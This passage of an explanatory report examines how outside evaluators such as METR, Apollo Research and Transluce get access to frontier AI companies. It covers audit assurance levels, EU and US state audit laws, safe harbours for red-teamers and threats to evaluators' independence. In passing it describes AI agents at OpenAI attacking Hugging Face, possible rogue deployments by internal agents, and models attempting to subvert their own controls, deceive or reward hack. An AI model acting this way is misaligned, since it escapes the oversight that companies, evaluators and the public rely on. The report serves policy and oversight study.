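| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a test) |
| Goodfire | What the internal workings of models reveal about problems during training |

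Apollo will send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring separately. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI, on OpenAI's devices, for six weeks from early December. They can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

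Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's general protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between organizations with conflicting interests. Screening for security is reasonable, but a company that can reject individuals could also reject those most likely to cause it trouble.

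If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to a contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the strongest argument for admitting evaluators is that dangers arise before release. The committee overseeing OpenAI will receive the complete report, including what is withheld from the public.

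### How an employee's account reaches the public

Under its terms, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI officially confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring missed one group of internal coding agents for two weeks in October.

1. If OpenAI has pre-approved the engineer, they can discuss it. If an engineer without approval gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.
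2. Apollo looks for the gap in the monitoring records it can see. If it finds the gap there, it doesn't need an attestation.
3. If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI gives one, Apollo can include the finding in its report.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo must leave out the engineer's account. It can say that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions.
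5. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential details, such as how the monitoring works. It can't do so simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because the engineer might be mistaken, or might not know that another system was watching those agents, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the facts. But OpenAI can also keep a true and embarrassing account out of the report by declining to confirm it. OpenAI also learns from the request what someone has said, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who, so some employees will probably say less.

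### Less than Altman promised

The pilots don't provide the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes the pilots but thinks they look like a retreat from that pledge.

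Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of documents may never learn that a relevant one was left off.

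These limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion (undermining the controls on themselves or their successors) during internal use. A single clear attempt in the records would disprove the claim. To confirm it, Apollo would need to see nearly all of the models' internal work, or have good reason to think that its sample was representative. If OpenAI selects the records and Apollo finds nothing, Apollo can report only that it saw no attempt in the records it was shown.

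OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, since assessors can have deep access on one subject and still have far less access than an employee.

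Seven weeks before accepting these terms, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo presents the pilot as a step towards such access, and says it was essential that OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It plans two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

That right improves on earlier practice. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 made the terms of the agreement confidential and required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Under the new terms, readers can at least learn how much an assessor was allowed to see. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled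 the details.

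## The case for oversight that does not depend on the company's consent

Every arrangement described so far lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Some critics of this dependence want the law to require audits, and some want it to protect researchers who test public products without asking permission. Others think safety researchers shouldn't cooperate at all with companies racing to build dangerous systems.

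### What an audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors, as the paper defines them, verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They must be independent of the company and have deep, secure access to non-public information. This definition excludes a company's internal audit team, which isn't independent, and a researcher using a public chatbot, who lacks the necessary access.

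The paper also contains a good argument for making such audits mandatory rather than voluntary. Audits take money and staff time. If only careful companies accept them, those companies bear an expense that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to careless companies. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing.

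Like Apollo Research, Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to assess the company as a whole. If a company had a well-filtered public chatbot and an unfiltered internal agent that could change its training code, an accurate report on the chatbot would mislead anyone who judged the whole company by it.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth:

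| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with black-box access and some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problems in one system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
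| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | The company is complying even if it has been trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, or chips that someone tampered with before delivery |

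Suppose a company secretly trains a model on computers that it says are serving customers. An AAL-1 auditor would accept the company's account. An AAL-2 auditor might inspect a sample of the computing records and miss the secret run. An AAL-3 auditor would account for all major computing use and should notice the discrepancy, provided the records are genuine. An AAL-4 auditor would allow for forged records and check the machines themselves. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

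They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Frontier companies can easily afford this, so feasibility limits audits more than cost does. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 looked infeasible. A law passed now could realistically require AAL-2, but a determined company could still deceive its auditor at that level.

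On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with selected records at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. METR's work inside Anthropic has more of AAL-2's features because it lasted months and involved internal systems.

The plan would also discourage companies from refusing requests. If a company denies access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. For example, if OpenAI declined without good reason to confirm an employee's account, the auditor could report the refusal and also give the company a worse overall opinion.

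They would leave most audits to private organizations, because governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and assess and reduce their risks. Developers can do the testing internally or through outsiders. But companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

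Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act another way. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties with fines. The European system therefore depends less on companies' consent than the American one, although the explicit commitment to outside testing is still voluntary.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means. It names three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match each one to a concrete level of access:

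- **Access Level 1** (best practice) combines black-box access with basic information, such as the model's standing instructions and a description of its safeguards. Evaluators get at least 20 business days. This might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **Access Level 2** (the state of the art) adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
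- **Access Level 3** (more innovative) adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

Under this scheme, if a model showed a large jump in hacking ability, evaluators could train it further on hacking exercises to see how much it improved. With Level 1 access, they could only test it on the exercises without further training.

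The levels are the researchers' own reading of the Code, and regulators don't have to adopt that reading. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. But their reading gives evaluators something definite to ask for, and the researchers think companies can clearly achieve Level 2.

The standards can also rise as practice improves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access. By November, OpenAI had agreed to host Apollo's team for four months. If other companies do the same, a regulator could reasonably treat longer access as the state of the art, so voluntary pilots may raise the legal standard for every company.

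### What American law requires

US federal law doesn't yet require outside evaluation. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines for the pledges in its September accord. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

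Some companies say they would accept more oversight. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

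The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must say whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the larger penalty is less than 1% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

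The audit has a narrower purpose than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. Each company must write and follow its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework. The yearly schedule is another weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make some findings misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each conclusion and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

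The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does avoid discouraging early outside testing, because it doesn't count giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation as deploying it. A company can therefore give evaluators access months before release without yet having to publish the transparency report required at deployment.

California and New York require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but Levi and colleagues say neither state requires an independent audit. California has, however, begun to regulate auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had approved a framework for organizations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

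Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains the two California laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates the registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration could keep out incompetent or dishonest firms. But if the state defines an audit broadly, registration could also burden academics and small nonprofits that test models without a company's invitation. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

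These state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override them with a federal law that requires less.

### Legal protection for testing from outside

Researchers can test a public model without the developer's invitation, but they risk losing their accounts. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, producing dangerous material or reverse-engineering the model. Companies need such rules against real attackers. But a researcher checking whether a safeguard works has to do some of the same things, and an automated system may close the researcher's account whatever the purpose of the test.

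A company can also use its rules against a critic. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. They reported that Midjourney had banned Southen after he posted early results.

The legal risk is harder to judge. In the United States, a company might sue a researcher for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research into other harms, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. A researcher without a university's lawyers might drop a project to avoid the legal risk.

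*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise two protections to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour from losing their accounts. To keep companies from protecting only friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal against a suspension.

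A company could withdraw a promise like this, but a law could make the protection permanent. The law would have to distinguish researchers from criminals who call themselves researchers, most plausibly by what they did. A researcher would collect no more dangerous material than the test needed, leave other users' data alone, and report the flaw before publicizing it.

The EU Code already contains limited protection for independent evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those they give access to for testing after release. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days after learning of them. Because the promise covers evaluators the company has accepted, an uninvited critic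 may still have no protection.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing.

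Disclosing AI flaws is complicated because the same weakness often affects several companies' models. If a researcher discovers that a certain style of request gets one company's chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, the same style may work on other companies' chatbots. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form and a shared centre to coordinate disclosure.

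1. The researcher fills in the form, recording the model's version, how to reproduce the flaw and who could be harmed.
2. The centre sends the report to that company and to any others whose models may share the flaw.
3. The companies have an agreed period to investigate and fix it.
4. The researcher publishes the finding, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers.

Without such a centre, the researcher would have to find a contact at every company, and some companies might never hear of the problem. These reports cover weaknesses, including those that have not yet hurt anyone, while incident-reporting laws cover events that have already happened.

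Even well-protected outsiders can study only what the company has released, with its safeguards and usage limits in force. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies may offer their most dangerous systems only to selected customers, or use them only internally. A safe harbour would therefore have done little to help outsiders discover a problem like the behaviour of OpenAI's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face. It is better suited to finding flaws that affect millions of ordinary users, because many independent researchers can look for them at once.

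### Refusing to cooperate

The argument for refusing to work with a company is that cooperation itself can do harm. The company can tell customers, recruits, investors and lawmakers that respected outsiders examine its work. It gains credibility as soon as it announces the arrangement, but any improvement in safety comes later and depends on the company, because the evaluators can't stop a training run or a release. If that credibility helps the company raise money, hire researchers or argue that new laws are unnecessary, the evaluators may speed up the work they fear, even if their reports are accurate.

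*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, supports part of this argument. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organized the statement, also says Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development and lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

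In the statement, the signatories don't ask researchers to stop working with Anthropic, and some of them favour outside access. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at Harvard, signed it and co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and Charnock and colleagues' paper on expanding access. Thomas Wolf, who also signed, co-founded Hugging Face, which has discussed evaluation work with Anthropic. They evidently think a researcher can examine a company without endorsing it.

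Other critics have described how cooperation can serve a company's interests. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who also signed the statement, had earlier served on a European Commission expert group on AI. In a 2019 essay, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger argued that industry cultivates debates about ethics to delay regulation. Meredith Whittaker, who later became president of the Signal Foundation, made the related argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that researchers who rely on companies for data and computing power give those companies influence over what they study. Neither essay is about embedded evaluators, but both concerns apply to them.

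The commercial benefit of giving outside researchers access is plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic announced METR's access five weeks before its share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Investors had many other reasons to buy, so the timing doesn't show that METR's access influenced them.

It is also unclear whether cooperation holds back regulation. Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on auditing in 2026, while evaluators were working with the companies. The argument that it does is stronger at the federal level, where an administration that opposes state regulation can point to voluntary auditors as evidence that companies are policing themselves.

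Those who favour cooperation reply that waiting for the law would leave a long gap. Illinois passed its Act in July 2026, but the first audits aren't due until 2028, and companies could develop several generations of models in between. An evaluator who turns down access now would miss the period when outsiders might still influence how companies train and monitor those models.

Refusal could also weaken the compulsory audits once they begin. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reprinted a *Chicago Tribune* column arguing that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Many of the people who could do this work are at the groups now running pilots with companies. If they refused to take part, auditors would have to learn the work with little experience of how a frontier company operates.

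A company also wouldn't necessarily lose credibility if one group refused to work with it. If METR or Apollo declined, the company could hire a consulting firm with less expertise and still announce that it had met the White House deadline. Refusal would be more effective if the most respected evaluators refused together and explained why.

A group can also publish its conditions for working with a company in advance, and leave if the company breaks them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists such conditions, but signing it doesn't oblige anyone to turn down a weaker offer. Apollo, for example, accepted narrower access from OpenAI than it had called for. As long as evaluators compete for access that only the company can grant, each has a reason to accept terms that all of them consider too weak.

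## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies that admit them?

An evaluator that accepts poor terms to gain access to a company may also soften its findings to keep that access. Other sources of pressure are money, the company's rights over what the evaluator publishes, and friendships between the two staffs. METR is the most useful example because it has piloted assessments with five leading companies and has described its own compromises in some detail.

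### Money and free model use

The most obvious pressure on an evaluator is the fear of losing its next contract. METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments of companies.

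Free use of models is the large exception. Companies measure use of their models in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and METR accepts a significant number of free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. An attacker used up $600,000 worth of free credits in March 2026, which gives an idea of the scale. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR would have to pay for the computing itself or drop experiments.

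Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts free tokens isn't financially independent. The objection is fair, but free tokens are probably a weaker incentive than a fee, because several competing companies supply them and METR can't pay salaries with them.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend, financially or operationally, on the company they evaluate. Its own arrangement with METR may not meet that standard, because METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Some operational dependence is unavoidable when evaluators work inside a company.

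### Access

Even an honest evaluator can reach a skewed finding if the company chooses the evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. If Anthropic had left out an awkward result, METR might not have known to ask for it.

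METR's main protection against selected evidence is to list the evidence it used, so readers can discount the conclusion accordingly. Employee-level access would protect better, but it also gives evaluators more to lose from a conflict with the company. A team that has spent months learning a company's systems and needs them for its next project has a stronger reason to avoid conflict than a team that only had a login.

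### Publication rights

Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, which appeared in the model's system card, the document a company publishes to describe a new model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the terms of their review allowed Anthropic to veto it or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. The METR team made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any of the review's conclusions.

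A company's veto over a report can affect it even if the company never uses the veto, because evaluators may leave out whatever would provoke it, and no reader could detect the omission. METR opens its reports by stating what rights the company had over the text and how the company used them. It has also begun to negotiate narrower rights, which let a company remove confidential information but not block a conclusion.

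### Social ties and effective altruism

Friendships between evaluators and company staff are harder to regulate than fees. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Even without intending a favour, an evaluator may find a friend's explanation more convincing than a stranger's, or hesitate to write that the friend's team was careless.

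People also move between evaluators and AI companies, and some have family on the other side. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

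Critics in the policy debate also complain that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members have long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR, among others, for ties to both the movement and the companies.

These complaints imply opposite errors, because ties to a company should make an evaluator lenient and a shared fear of AI should make it alarmist. METR's published work doesn't look especially alarmist. Its founding team found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, and in November 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy, which has roots in effective altruism, and Pew and Packard, which don't.

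AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a good reason to let former employees evaluate models, but a weaker one for letting them evaluate the colleagues they have just left. An evaluation organization could keep recent employees off the team assessing their former company and still use their expertise.

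### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

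METR organized its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small edits to improve accuracy or add information. This arrangement was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

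Each company could also leave the pilot without any public announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. If one company's monitoring had turned out to be much worse than the others', that company could have read its private report and withdrawn, and METR would have published a more reassuring report about the remaining three. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

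A company could also remove or anonymize its own non-public information. METR says companies removed a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims. The report didn't flag each removal, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work relies on good relationships with the companies. It acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question.

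Leaving out a weak claim is good practice. It biases a report only if the evaluator holds claims that flatter the company to a lower standard, and outsiders can't check that without the private reports. The decision not to compare the four companies was probably a greater loss to the public. Customers and lawmakers would want to know which company supervised its agents worst, and METR may have been the only outside body able to tell them.

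METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that the concessions changed its main answer. But its admission is strong evidence that an evaluator can refuse all payment and still adjust its work to keep a company's goodwill.

### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's later assessment at Anthropic was narrower and deeper, and estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

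METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the measurement relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The estimates varied a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
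|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.9 means that if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by 19. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

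METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He thinks the assessment persuaded many people that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, could happen sooner than they had expected.

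Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers without access to it had to take much on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

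Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help its rivals do the same. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. An evaluator's sympathies can most easily sway its judgement when the evidence is ambiguous, and no outsider can repeat the judgement made here.

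Anthropic had a full veto over the text of the October review and removed nothing, whereas in November it had only a right to redact and removed a great deal. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen more by then. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report for the October review, while the November team spent eleven weeks going through internal data. If this pattern holds, evaluators with deeper access will have firmer grounds for their conclusions, but the public will see a smaller share of the evidence.

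### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argued on 16 September 2026, days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators, that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The most serious charge concerns social ties. Rules for accountants would generally bar someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed such rules.

Gyges also traces a funding link between METR and investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its principal donors have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but METR received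 $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told the press that it has about 35. METR also knows that Anthropic can remove it at any time, which no bank can do to its regulator.

METR's record since then is a partial test of its independence. A captured evaluator probably wouldn't publish conclusions that embarrass its host, and METR has published several. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

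METR also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public report, from August, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR needed access to the private report to make this criticism, and an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would not have made it.

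This is limited evidence. Anthropic may not have minded the finding that its research was accelerating, because Amodei had already named that as his first concern in September. The finding came two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors may even have liked it. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It has not yet had to tell a company that let it in that a model is too dangerous to keep using, which is the finding a company would most want to prevent.

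Gyges is therefore probably wrong that METR's ties leave it unable to contradict Anthropic, and right that METR can't constrain it. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, which was enough to answer one question about the company but far too little to monitor all of it. Gyges also proposes a useful remedy, which is for METR to have an accounting firm review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and be more informative than METR's own assurances.

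### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and the company can fire those employees. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

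All three dispute the account of their dismissal. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR.

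The other two gave different accounts. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. The three said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

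In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, after the researchers had published their letter, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not disclosed what each researcher did. It told Forlini of several policy violations but did not link the dismissals to METR.

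The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A person whose job is to brief an evaluator could share more than the company had authorized, and a company could use a loosely written policy to remove someone who had been too helpful. In either case, evaluators may learn less, because employees who don't know where their colleagues went wrong will tend to say less than the rules allow. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but the employees who inform them face a more immediate risk.

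The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI continued the work and six weeks later announced a pilot with METR and three other organizations, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised in September.

### What would settle the matter

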